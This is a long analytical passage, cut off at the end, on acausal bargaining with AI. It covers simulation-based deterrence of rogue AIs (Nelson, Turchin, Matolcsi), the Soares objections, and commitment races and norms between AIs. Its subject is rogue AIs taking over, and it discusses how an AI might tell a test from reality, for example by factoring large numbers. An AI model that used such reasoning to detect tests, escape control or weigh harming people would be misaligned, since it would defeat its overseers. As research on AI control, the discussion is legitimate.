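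If the benevolent AIs have an enemy, each side has to use as many resources as the other to keep its share. Turchin expects the benevolent side would have to turn most of the available matter into computers, in every universe where it exists. AIs on both sides would also try to increase the measure of the minds they run. He calls the result an "anthropic monster", after the utility monster, an imaginary being that gets so much happiness from resources that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

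He acknowledges that the benevolent AIs could have used the same resources to create many new, much happier people, or to do interesting things that we cannot yet imagine. He also notes that if they took over most of the matter in the universe, they would prevent alien civilizations from developing there. In the forum discussion, he worried that the universe might fill up with simulations that try to resurrect every ant that ever lived.

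A mistake could also be disastrous, because an AI that knows how to rescue all suffering minds is close to one that knows how to torture them. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of benevolence might fill the universe with pictures of smiling faces. Turchin therefore does not want anyone to build the rescue into an AI's goals until the AI is superintelligent, has proved benevolent and can judge for itself whether the plan is good.

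He suggests that the benevolent AIs could keep resources for other goods by capping what they spend on rescues, or by using a random process so that only some of them take part. But a hostile AI that could predict the cap would know exactly how much it had to spend to overcome it.

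## Simulations used to deter or to pay a rival

The two sides in a measure war compete by copying people, but they could also copy each other. Suppose that in some worlds people keep control of the AI they build, and in others they lose it. Where they keep control, they can simulate the AIs that defeated them elsewhere and reward or punish those AIs for how they treat people. An AI that has just taken over a planet might then wonder whether it is in one of these simulations. This reverses indexical blackmail, because the agent in doubt is now the most powerful one in its world, and those making the demand are weak or do not exist yet.

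### Nelson's deterrent

Nelson described two ways 2040 might go. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do it. In 2007 Nelson publicly promised that, if the friendly AI came first, the friendly AI would run a copy of the rogue AI in a simulation and switch the copy off if it destroyed the simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that knew about the promise could not be sure it was not the copy.

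Nelson also made a more general promise, which Turchin quotes in *Message to Any Future AI*. In 2050, Nelson would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best if someone had made it in 2007, and would then act as if that promise had been made. Turchin points out that the rogue AI may not believe Nelson will ever have a friendly AI to ask. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson described the plan as a possible last line of defence, not a foolproof one.

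To strengthen the threat, Turchin asks any friendly AI, anywhere in the universe, to simulate the most probable rogue AIs in very large numbers and punish those that do not behave benevolently. A rogue AI that complied by imitating a friendly one might run such tests too, which would further increase the share of AIs being tested.

### Hobson's counterargument

A simulated AI may have nothing to lose by being switched off. Turchin credits this objection to Donald Hobson, who commented on an early version of *Message to Any Future AI*. If a rogue AI values only what happens in the real world, nothing it does in a simulation matters to it, so it should act as if it is real even if it suspects it is not. Dave, the operator in Armstrong's scenario, had the same reason to refuse to release the AI if he cared only about keeping it confined.

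Turchin's best reply is that builders may test an AI in a simulation before they release it. If it fails, they will never run it in the real world, so its behaviour in the test has real consequences. This gives an AI a good reason to behave well when its own builders test it, but Nelson's friendly AI does not intend to release the rogue. Turchin also suggests that aliens or other AIs in the real world may be watching, and would not trust an AI that had turned on its makers. That may be true, but it is a separate argument that does not involve simulations.

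Turchin estimates that an AI should assign at least a 50% chance to being in a simulation, a 10% chance to the simulation being a test of its behaviour, and a 10% chance to the test being about whether it is violent towards its creators. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. Since sparing people would take perhaps a millionth of its resources, he concludes that the AI gains 5,000 times what it gives up. But this assumes that an AI switched off in a simulation loses everything, which Hobson denies.

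### Matolcsi's offer

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses a similar method of control called "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turns this into a detailed offer of a reward outside the simulation. This answers Hobson, because the AI's behaviour in the simulation now affects how much of the real world it gets.

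Matolcsi imagines a future in which people have built an AI that shares their goals and have spread through much of the universe. They use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build AI, and they watch what a rogue AI does when it takes over in one of these simulations. The simulators reveal themselves and give the rogue AI 10 planets if it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code, it gets at best a server to run on.

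The AI must commit itself before it investigates. A real AI would become increasingly confident that it was real as it spread through space, because simulators would be unlikely to simulate such a large world, but by then it would already have committed itself to leaving people alone.

The offer would not prevent all killing. The simulators would reduce the payment for each death, but a few planets matter little to an AI that might win a universe by striking first. An AI might also dismiss the argument and prefer the planet in front of it to a reward from simulators it has never seen. Matolcsi considers this one of the most serious problems with the plan.

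### When the AI should accept

Suppose evolved life keeps control of its AI in half of all worlds, and each of these worlds then runs two simulations of a takeover. For every two worlds, there is one real rogue AI and two simulated ones. A newly made AI that knows only this should be 2/3 confident that it is simulated.

More generally, let *p* be the fraction of worlds in which evolved life keeps control, and *N* the number of simulations that each of them runs. The AI's credence that it is simulated is then

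*q* = *pN* / (*pN* + 1 − *p*)

If *R* is the reward for complying and *C* is what complying costs a real AI, it should comply when

*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

With *q* = 2/3, a reward of 10 planets and a loss of one planet, complying has an expected gain of 6.7 planets and an expected loss of a third of a planet.

This assumes that worlds of both kinds exist. If there is only one world, and it had an even chance of going either way, an AI that reasons by SIA still has a credence of 2/3. An AI that reasons by SSA, with a reference class of only the rogue AIs in this position, has a credence of 1/2 however many simulations there are, but it should still accept 10 planets for one.

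Substituting the formula for *q* into the condition gives

*p* × *N* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Each successful world gives out a total of *N* × *R*. The table shows how the minimum total rises as success becomes rarer.

| Worlds in which evolved life keeps control | Credence in being simulated, with 2 simulations | Simulations needed for a credence of 2/3 | Total payment must exceed (if *C* is 1 planet) |
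|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 2 | 1 planet |
| 10% | 18% | 18 | 9 planets |
| 1% | 2% | 198 | 99 planets |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | about 2 million | about a million planets |

The AI may have to give up much more than a planet to spare people. If the quickest way to start colonizing space would make the Earth uninhabitable, sparing people means a delay. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. He puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million after allowing for aliens who are expanding towards us. If half of worlds succeed, they would have to give the AI slightly more than that fraction of their resources. If only 1% succeed, they would have to give about a millionth. If fewer than about one in 100 million succeed, even all their resources would not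 be enough.

### Does the number of simulations matter?

A successful world could run a million simulations that each give an AI 10 planets, or one that gives it 10 million. An AI that wants as many planets as possible would value these options equally. Soares therefore argued in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the simulations are unnecessary. He sees the plan as just a trade in which people who survive give up planets on behalf of those who do not.

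In Soares's example, people survive in one of every billion branches and run a trillion simulations there. The odds that a given AI is simulated are then 1,000 to 1. But the trillion simulated AIs must share whatever the survivors can give, so each can get at most a trillionth of a universe. Even an AI that is 99.9% sure it is simulated should therefore refuse if complying would mean giving up more than about a billionth of its universe if it is real. It should give more weight to the possibility that it is real because far more is at stake in that case.

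Soares first presented this as a reason to reject the whole proposal, but withdrew that conclusion when another commenter pointed out that Matolcsi asks for only one planet. A planet is far less than a billionth of the reachable universe, while a year's delay could mean losing more than a billionth.

Matolcsi agrees that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI of this kind. He would still run many, because the first AI to take over may not reason so carefully, and a high chance of being in a simulation might persuade it even if a trade with distant worlds would not.

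### A threat or an offer?

An offer of 10 planets to an AI that wants paperclips is a payment, so the AI has no reason to refuse it for fear of inviting more threats. If it were known to refuse, nobody would run the simulations, and it would lose the chance of getting the planets. By contrast, Turchin's request that friendly AIs punish simulated rogue AIs is a threat. Matolcsi rejects such punishment, mostly on moral grounds, and adds that a smart AI might not give in to the threat.

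The offer looks more like a threat to an AI that cares mainly about its own survival. For an AI like this, Matolcsi proposes to ask for more. A simulated AI that hands over power to a successor that shares human goals is certain to survive. One that only spares people has a 50% chance, and one that harms them has at most a 25% chance. Suppose that the AI gives 2/3 to being simulated and that a real AI would survive whatever it chose. Its chance of survival is then:

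- handing over power: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 100%
- only sparing people: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67%
- harming people: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%

Once the simulations exist, handing over power is the AI's best choice. Without them, the AI would be certain to survive without giving up anything. The simulators made refusal worse by creating copies that they may switch off, and they would have had no reason to do so if they had expected the AI to refuse. Soares considers such offers to AIs that value their own experiences to be threats, which a sensible AI would ignore.

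Matolcsi replies that he asks such an AI to give up little and gives it something very good in return. He also wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it exists, partly so that nobody can count the plan as a threat. This does not fully answer Soares, because an AI can be glad to exist even if its prospects would have been better had nobody simulated it. Matolcsi later agreed that this version would probably fail, though his reason was that other simulators could make demands on the same AI.

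A critic of Nelson's plan had raised a similar objection, arguing that a rogue AI would have an incentive to make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would see that it had already done this and that threats were useless. Someone replied that this protects rogue AIs in general only if all of them do it, and only if every such simulation counts as a threat. An AI that made itself unable to understand Matolcsi's basic offer would lose the planets.

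### Who would pay?

Soares doubts that there are enough successful worlds to pay for the others. Whether people keep control of AI may already be almost settled, even if we don't know which way, so a 20% credence that they will does not mean that they do in 20% of the quantum branches that start from today. If success required 75 quantum coin tosses to all land the right way, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would succeed. Soares estimates that the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star for the failed branches, even if they gave up all their matter.

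Matolcsi replies that the payers could come from worlds that branched off from ours 200 years ago rather than today, or from any civilization similar enough to have had the same idea. Soares agrees that more of these would survive, but says they would also have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to care about ours.

Matolcsi and a commenter called Ryan also argued that such tiny odds are hard to reconcile with Soares's work on AI safety. Suppose that Soares's existence makes a takeover less likely by one part in 10 billion. His birth depended on small random events decades ago, so quantum luck can change the odds of a takeover by at least that much, vastly more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Even a week of his work, gained because he happened not to fall ill, would lower the odds by about one part in 10 trillion. Soares accepted that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if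 they started 50 years ago. He was less sure about starting today, and thought it hopeless for people who could already hear the AI's factories coming.

The reply shows that 2⁻⁷⁵ is probably much too low, but it doesn't show that the survivors have enough resources to compensate the AIs. If one world in 10 billion succeeded, it would have to give up more than 10 billion planets, a small part of a universe, to save one planet in each of the others. To compensate the AIs for a delay that lost each of them one part in 100 million of its universe, it would need about 100 universes.

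Ryan suggested that civilizations could insure one another. If three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, their inhabitants could all agree that any planet that keeps control will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others. Each population's chance of survival would then rise from 50% to 87.5%, because it would be lost only if all three planets lost control.

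Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. More capable civilizations could work out that they were at less risk and decline to join. Ryan answered that everyone would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. Soares also thought that failures might be closely correlated. If the three planets always failed or succeeded together, the agreement would not help any of them.

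### Could the AI tell?

Before Matolcsi's post, Soares had argued that a rogue AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation we could build. The AI could test for this, such as by factoring very large numbers. Matolcsi accepts that present-day people could not fool it, but his simulators have the resources of many galaxies, and they only need to fool a young AI that has not yet built anything much smarter than itself. If necessary, they could let life evolve on a physical planet under a sky of fake stars. They could also interfere with the AI's sensors or its thinking, although Matolcsi is unsure whether this would be ethical.

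Turchin proposes in *Message to Any Future AI* nesting simulations inside one another, with a random number of levels. An AI that broke out of one would not know whether it had reached the real world or another test.

If the simulators refused on ethical grounds to simulate conscious AIs, any conscious AI would know that it was real. Matolcsi therefore allows them to simulate conscious AIs, except any that would never be glad to exist. A permanently miserable AI could then conclude that it was real and kill everyone. He thinks such an AI is unlikely, and would rather accept this risk than simulate one.

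Soares also had a subtler argument that a real AI could be confident it was real. The survivors have to guess which AI destroyed people elsewhere. He compared this to guessing the arrangement of particles in a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Plausible arrangements are easy to invent, but almost none of them would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, nearly all the AIs that the survivors invented might never arise in reality. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ equally plausible AIs, the survivors would need about 10³⁰ simulations to cover them all.

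Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same problem. It can see that its makers have two eyes and that gravity on its planet has a certain strength, but it doesn't know whether such details are more typical of real worlds or of simulated ones, so these details should leave its credence at 2/3. The simulated AI also doesn't have to be a copy of the real one. If one AI wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and neither can tell which of them is real, both have reason to give up one planet for a chance at getting ten.

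The two agreed to bet $100 on the question and let a panel of judges decide. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded. He accepted that the survivors could look for planets where life was evolving, hide, and wait for the inhabitants to launch a rogue AI, so they would not have to invent anything. Another commenter still thought an ideal reasoner would lean towards thinking it was real, because locating an AI inside a simulation takes a longer description than locating a real one. Matolcsi thought the two descriptions would be about equally long.

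Soares kept his broader conclusion. If the survivors are watching a real planet, they do not need to hide. They can offer the AI a star in exchange for its makers, or for stored records of their minds, and give the makers another star to live around. A rogue AI might therefore keep such records in case it met an alien buyer. But people's fate would depend on what the buyer wanted them for, so Soares expects that fate to be strange rather than good.

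### Rival simulators

One commenter objected that a rogue AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it could simulate young AIs and reward those that ignored people. If rogue AIs win in most worlds, they can also do this with fewer resources.

Suppose people win in 1% of worlds and run 198 simulations in each. Rogue AIs can match the total by running just two simulations in each world they win. A young AI should then assign a 40% probability to being in a human simulation, 40% to being in a rogue AI's simulation and 20% to being real. If the human simulators give it 10 planets for sparing people and the rogue AIs give it nothing, the young AI should still spare people, because it expects to gain four planets and lose 0.2. The rogue AIs would have to give it more than 9.5 planets for each refusal to change its mind. They would then give up more than 19 planets in each world they controlled,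 in order to gain one.

This supports Matolcsi's reply that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. A rogue AI that wants as many planets as possible would not give up 19 planets to gain one, while many people would give up several distant planets to save the Earth. The rogue AI could give the planets to copies that share its goal, but it would have used them for that goal anyway, so the reward would not advance the goal any further. An AI that wants to survive is harder to predict. It might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let all the copies live. Matolcsi says he does not know how to reason about this case.

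Other simulators might want something different. A commenter asked whether we should be kind to crows, in case the simulators are descended from crows in a world where crows became the dominant species. Matolcsi expects few such simulators to care how we treat crows. But the people who ran his simulations might include some who had lived through the danger and remembered wanting such a deal. However, if an AI found many kinds of simulator equally likely, it might ignore them all.

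### Would the survivors keep the promise?

People who had survived the arrival of AI would have less reason to pay for other worlds. Matolcsi wants to commit his future self now because he fears that, after a million years of safety, he will no longer think one planet is worth giving up ten. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all their money on comic books as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only one hundred-millionth of their money.

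The AI does not need to be certain that they will pay. If it thinks there is an even chance that anyone will run the simulations, its credence that it is in a simulation falls from 2/3 to 1/2 under SIA, and from 1/2 to 1/3 under SSA with a single world. If it is offered 10 planets in return for one, it should accept under either assumption.

Some survivors might have moral reasons not to pay. With two simulations and a reward of 10 planets each, a successful world gives up 20 planets that it could have filled with happy people to save one planet elsewhere. Matolcsi concedes that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian. He would pay because he does not want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks that a small minority of survivors who felt the same could supply the planets.

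Another commenter asked why the survivors should pay the AI at all when they could simulate many possible worlds, find people about to be killed, and bring them into the real world. This is close to Turchin's rescue and also depends on whether a copy continues the person who dies. Matolcsi's plan does not depend on this, because the real AI spares the people already living on its planet.

Commenters also warned Matolcsi that a firm promise to trade with distant agents might expose him to blackmail by them. He settled for a weaker promise that, if he lives to see people succeed, he will argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it, unless someone has found a serious new objection.

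## Can these conflicts be settled?

Matolcsi's offer would settle a conflict by giving the AI planets in exchange for sparing people. Rivals competing over measure might also make a deal, because racing to make copies uses up resources that both could have kept. Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars, which destroy wealth that the two sides could have divided.

### Why a deal can beat a fight

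In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives an example in which two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of the fight to A and B, as fractions of the prize. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Both therefore prefer a settlement in which A's share is between

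*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total loss from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon assumes that each side has a true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they want. Even then, rational sides may fight because they have private information. If both people in the example are sure they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Each gains by appearing stronger than they are, so if they compare what they know, neither can take the other's word for it. Rational sides may also fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

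### Dividing measure between two rivals

Suppose two AIs compete for the measure of some mind. All of that measure is worth 100 to each of them, and one AI needs twice as many resources per copy as the other. In the contest described earlier, each spends 22.2, and the more efficient AI gets two thirds of the measure. They could instead agree to the same split and save what they would have spent.

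| | Share | Net gain from the contest | Net gain from agreeing on the same shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient AI | 66.7% | 44.4 | 66.7 |
| Other AI | 33.3% | 11.1 | 33.3 |

The efficient AI should accept any share above 44.4%, and the other any share above 11.1%. A wide range of deals would satisfy both, so they could still disagree over which to choose. The division that the contest would have produced is a natural choice, because neither AI has to give up any measure for peace.

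If measure is the number of copies, the agreement needs only three copies, two run by the more efficient AI and one by the less efficient AI. This gives them the same shares as two million and one million copies would. But such a small agreement is easy to cheat on. If the less efficient AI made seven more copies, its share would rise from 33% to 80%. If the two had 2,000 and 1,000 copies, seven more would add less than a fifth of a percentage point. The AIs could discourage cheating by keeping their unused resources ready for a response, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

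The deal must also save something that the rivals value. Two AIs that care only about their share of measure have no other use for their resources, so *a* and *b* are zero and the range shrinks to a single point. They gain nothing by agreeing unless they dislike risk. An AI that sees no value in less than a majority may even prefer to fight, because a 40% chance of getting everything is worth more to it than a guaranteed 40% share.

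Dr. Evil and the PDF have a different difficulty, because Dr. Evil cannot partly surrender. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since rivals can usually pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Dr. Evil and the PDF could draw lots too, but if he lost, he would still have his bomb and no reason to honour the result. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems of this sort.

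### Rivals who change, and rivals who disagree about measure

A bargain is especially hard to keep when one side is getting stronger. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers this one of the main reasons people and AIs might fight even if peace would be better for both.

Suppose a prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, each side loses 20 by going to war, and the winner keeps the prize for all the remaining years. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning now, but will have only a 20% chance after one year. If it fights now, it expects 0.7 × 1,000 − 20 = 680. If it waits, its rival can offer it the whole prize for the first year. But the rival will then expect 0.8 × 900 − 20 = 700 from a war over the remaining 900, so it will concede at most 200. Waiting is worth at most 300, so the stronger side attacks. The rival would promise more to prevent this, but would have no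 reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

An AI in a measure war would be in this position if it expected its rival to find a way to make copies with far fewer resources. Some bargains also change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is a dispute over whether AIs may improve themselves, in which any concession makes the AIs stronger in the next dispute. Giving up computing power has the same effect in a contest over measure, because the side that receives it can make more copies.

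The rivals may also disagree about what they are dividing. Suppose one AI counts copies and has very efficient computers, while the other weights copies by energy and has plenty of energy. Each might expect to win 90% of the measure. Fearon assumes that rational sides with the same information will reach the same beliefs, but no known evidence would settle a disagreement about measure.

In this case the disagreement could make a deal easier. The first AI could run 900 copies on 10 units of energy, and the second could run 100 copies on 90 units. The first would then have 90% of the copies and the second would use 90% of the energy, so each would think it had got what it wanted. The deal might not last if one of them changed its mind about measure.

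### Cooperating with agents elsewhere

Rivals in separate universes cannot make offers, watch each other's computers or punish cheating. Each can only predict what the other will do. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that they may still have good reason to cooperate.

The argument starts from a game that Oesterheld adapts from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply without talking to one another. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Defecting earns a player $5 more than cooperating, whatever the others do. But if everyone defects, each gets $5, and if everyone cooperates, each gets $38.

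The letter adds that the twenty think about such problems in similar ways. Oesterheld argues that each should therefore cooperate, because their own choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". An imperfect link between the choices can be enough. Giving up $5 is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, or each other person's probability of cooperating by about 13 percentage points.

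In a large enough universe, many agents with different goals face choices like this. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. They can achieve either one more unit of their own goal or 100 units of what agents elsewhere value, such as art, science and happy lives. Helping the others is evidence that similar agents in worlds full of suffering will reduce it when doing so takes little away from their own goals. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. An AI could apply this reasoning to a contest over measure and stop racing, because its restraint would be evidence that similar AIs elsewhere were also holding back.

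An agent who follows causal decision theory will not be persuaded, since its choice has no effect on the other universes. Agents who accept the reasoning must still be similar enough for their choices to be linked, and nobody knows how many are. They also have to guess one another's goals. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence of these goals, for example by studying how evolution shapes values.

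Measure is also poorly suited to trade. In Oesterheld's example, the helper gives up one unit and others gain 100, but if one AI gives up a percentage point of its share of measure, its rivals gain only that point. Any benefit from cooperation therefore has to come from the resources the AIs save. If some AIs that want people to suffer are also superrational, the weighted sum includes their goals. Their weight might be small, but rescuers who followed Oesterheld's advice might have to tolerate some torture in return for less of it overall.

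### Norms instead of separate bargains

The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects cooperation for another reason, which he calls "acausal normalcy". Stories about acausal trade, meaning trade between agents who can only predict each other, often involve one civilization simulating another that is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch points out that agents can reason about one another with proofs, which take much less computation.

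Let *x* mean that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose the members adopt policies that guarantee they will all cooperate if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. A result known as Payor's lemma shows that they will then cooperate:

1. By ordinary logic, *x* implies (□*x* → *x*).
2. Step 1 has a proof, so a proof of *x* can be extended into a proof of (□*x* → *x*). Therefore □*x* implies □(□*x* → *x*).
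3. By the policies, □(□*x* → *x*) implies *x*. Together with step 2, this proves that □*x* implies *x*.
4. Since step 3 is a proof of (□*x* → *x*), the condition in the policies is met, and everyone cooperates.

The circle closes without any simulations, but the members have to know one another's policies well enough to prove things about them.

Critch also thinks bargaining with one distant partner at a time is inefficient, and that civilizations would do better to work out which norms nearly all of them could accept, much as moral philosophers already try to do. He expects many of these norms to involve respecting boundaries. For example, a distant civilization should get our consent in some form before it fills our surroundings with copies of itself. Hostile AIs in a measure war would probably break this norm. Turchin's rescuers might break it too, unless they could assume that people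 in agony would agree to be copied.

This makes peace between civilizations somewhat more plausible, but Critch himself doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey such norms. One commenter objected that more powerful agents have less need to cooperate. An AI that already controlled most of the measure it wanted would have little to fear from others' disapproval, although it might not know how powerful the others were.

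### When doubt about being simulated helps

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have found a case in which agents cooperate because they do not know whether they are in a simulation. In this set-up, called recursive joint simulation, two AIs watch a simulation of themselves playing a game before they play it. The simulated AIs first watch a simulation of themselves, and so on. Each simulation has a small chance of failing to run, which ends the chain. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with no fixed end.

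Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each AI gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single game, each AI does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose each simulation has a 10% chance of failing and the AIs care only about payoffs in the real world. Each AI sees the results of all the simulations nested below it and defects if it has seen any defection.

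An AI that has seen *n* rounds of cooperation knows that the chain has at least *n* simulations. The chance that it has exactly *n*, in which case the AI is real, is 10%. If it cooperates, the real AIs cooperate and its real payoff is 3. If it defects, there is a 10% chance that it is real and gets 4, and a 90% chance that the real AIs will see the defection, defect themselves and get 2. Its expected payoff from defecting is

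0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2

The AI should therefore cooperate, and the same holds as long as its chance of being real is below one half. But two AIs that always defect also have no reason to change, so the simulations make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

Dave, threatened by his boxed AI, fears for himself because he may be a copy. The AIs here don't share this fear, and treat the possibility that they are simulated as a chance to influence the real world. They must be able to simulate each other accurately and watch the results together, which rivals in separate universes cannot do.

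### Extortion without contact

If distant agents can cooperate by predicting one another, they might also make threats that way. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, named after the forum user who proposed it in 2010. In this story, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it, or punishes copies of them.

A later forum poster imagined an alien in another quantum branch who controls a superintelligent AI. The alien has the AI simulate many worlds and finds someone thinking about this kind of alien. The alien then decides to torture a huge number of copies of that person unless the person does what it wants.

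The poster agreed that people cannot predict a superintelligent AI well enough to deal with it in this way, but thought that they could predict an alien. This seems doubtful, because the victim would have to work out that the alien exists, what it wants, and that it will punish copies who refuse and spare copies who comply. When another participant asked what the alien wanted, the poster said it could be almost anything. It might want someone to order chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, because of some remote effect on the AI that people will one day build. But a victim who does not know the demand cannot comply with it, so the alien gains nothing from the threat.

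Another alien might demand vanilla. Suppose one alien tortures *N* copies who refuse chocolate, and another tortures *B* copies who refuse vanilla. As in the brain race, a victim who prefers vanilla should order chocolate only if (*N* − *B*) × *T* is greater than *C*, which is how much the victim loses by giving up vanilla. If the victim has no reason to think *N* is larger than *B*, the expected difference is zero, and the victim should order vanilla even if the preference for it is slight.

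The poster took little comfort from this, because some copies would suffer whatever the victim did. But aliens who make threats only to get their way would have no reason to make the copies if rival threats left the victim unmoved. The poster's better objection is that aliens may share some aims, such as gaining resources, so their demands may not balance exactly. Even then, the victim would need to know which demands outweigh the others.

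The poster also argued that under the many-worlds interpretation, such an alien certainly exists in some branch. That may be true, but the branch could have a tiny weight. Suppose its weight is 10⁻²⁰ times that of the branches where the victim lives an ordinary life, and the alien makes a trillion copies of the victim. The copies' combined measure is 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁸, so the victim's odds of being one of them are 1 to 100 million. Complying is then worthwhile only if the torture is more than 100 million times as bad as complying. For even odds, the alien would have to make 10²⁰ copies.

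An alien with enough computing power might do so, and if copies in every branch counted equally, the low weight would be no protection. But the alien would still have to communicate its demand to someone it cannot contact. Armstrong's boxed AI can tell Dave its demand directly, so its threat is much stronger.

### Races to commit first

A policy of refusing threats may fail if the blackmailer has committed first. In a comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk), a critic of such policies adds that the blackmailer may have committed because it expected the victim to have a different policy.

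Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, calls this a commitment race. It is dangerous because agents that rush may bind themselves before they have thought carefully or learned what others have done.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so both may do this before either learns what the other has done. The successors' demands then add up to 120%, and neither can back down.

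Each AI could instead promise to demand 60% unless the other had already made an incompatible commitment. But a rival that knew about this exception could exploit it by committing to a high demand first. Each AI may therefore decide that committing unconditionally is safer, which brings back the original problem.

An AI may also protect itself by refusing to listen. In DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*|
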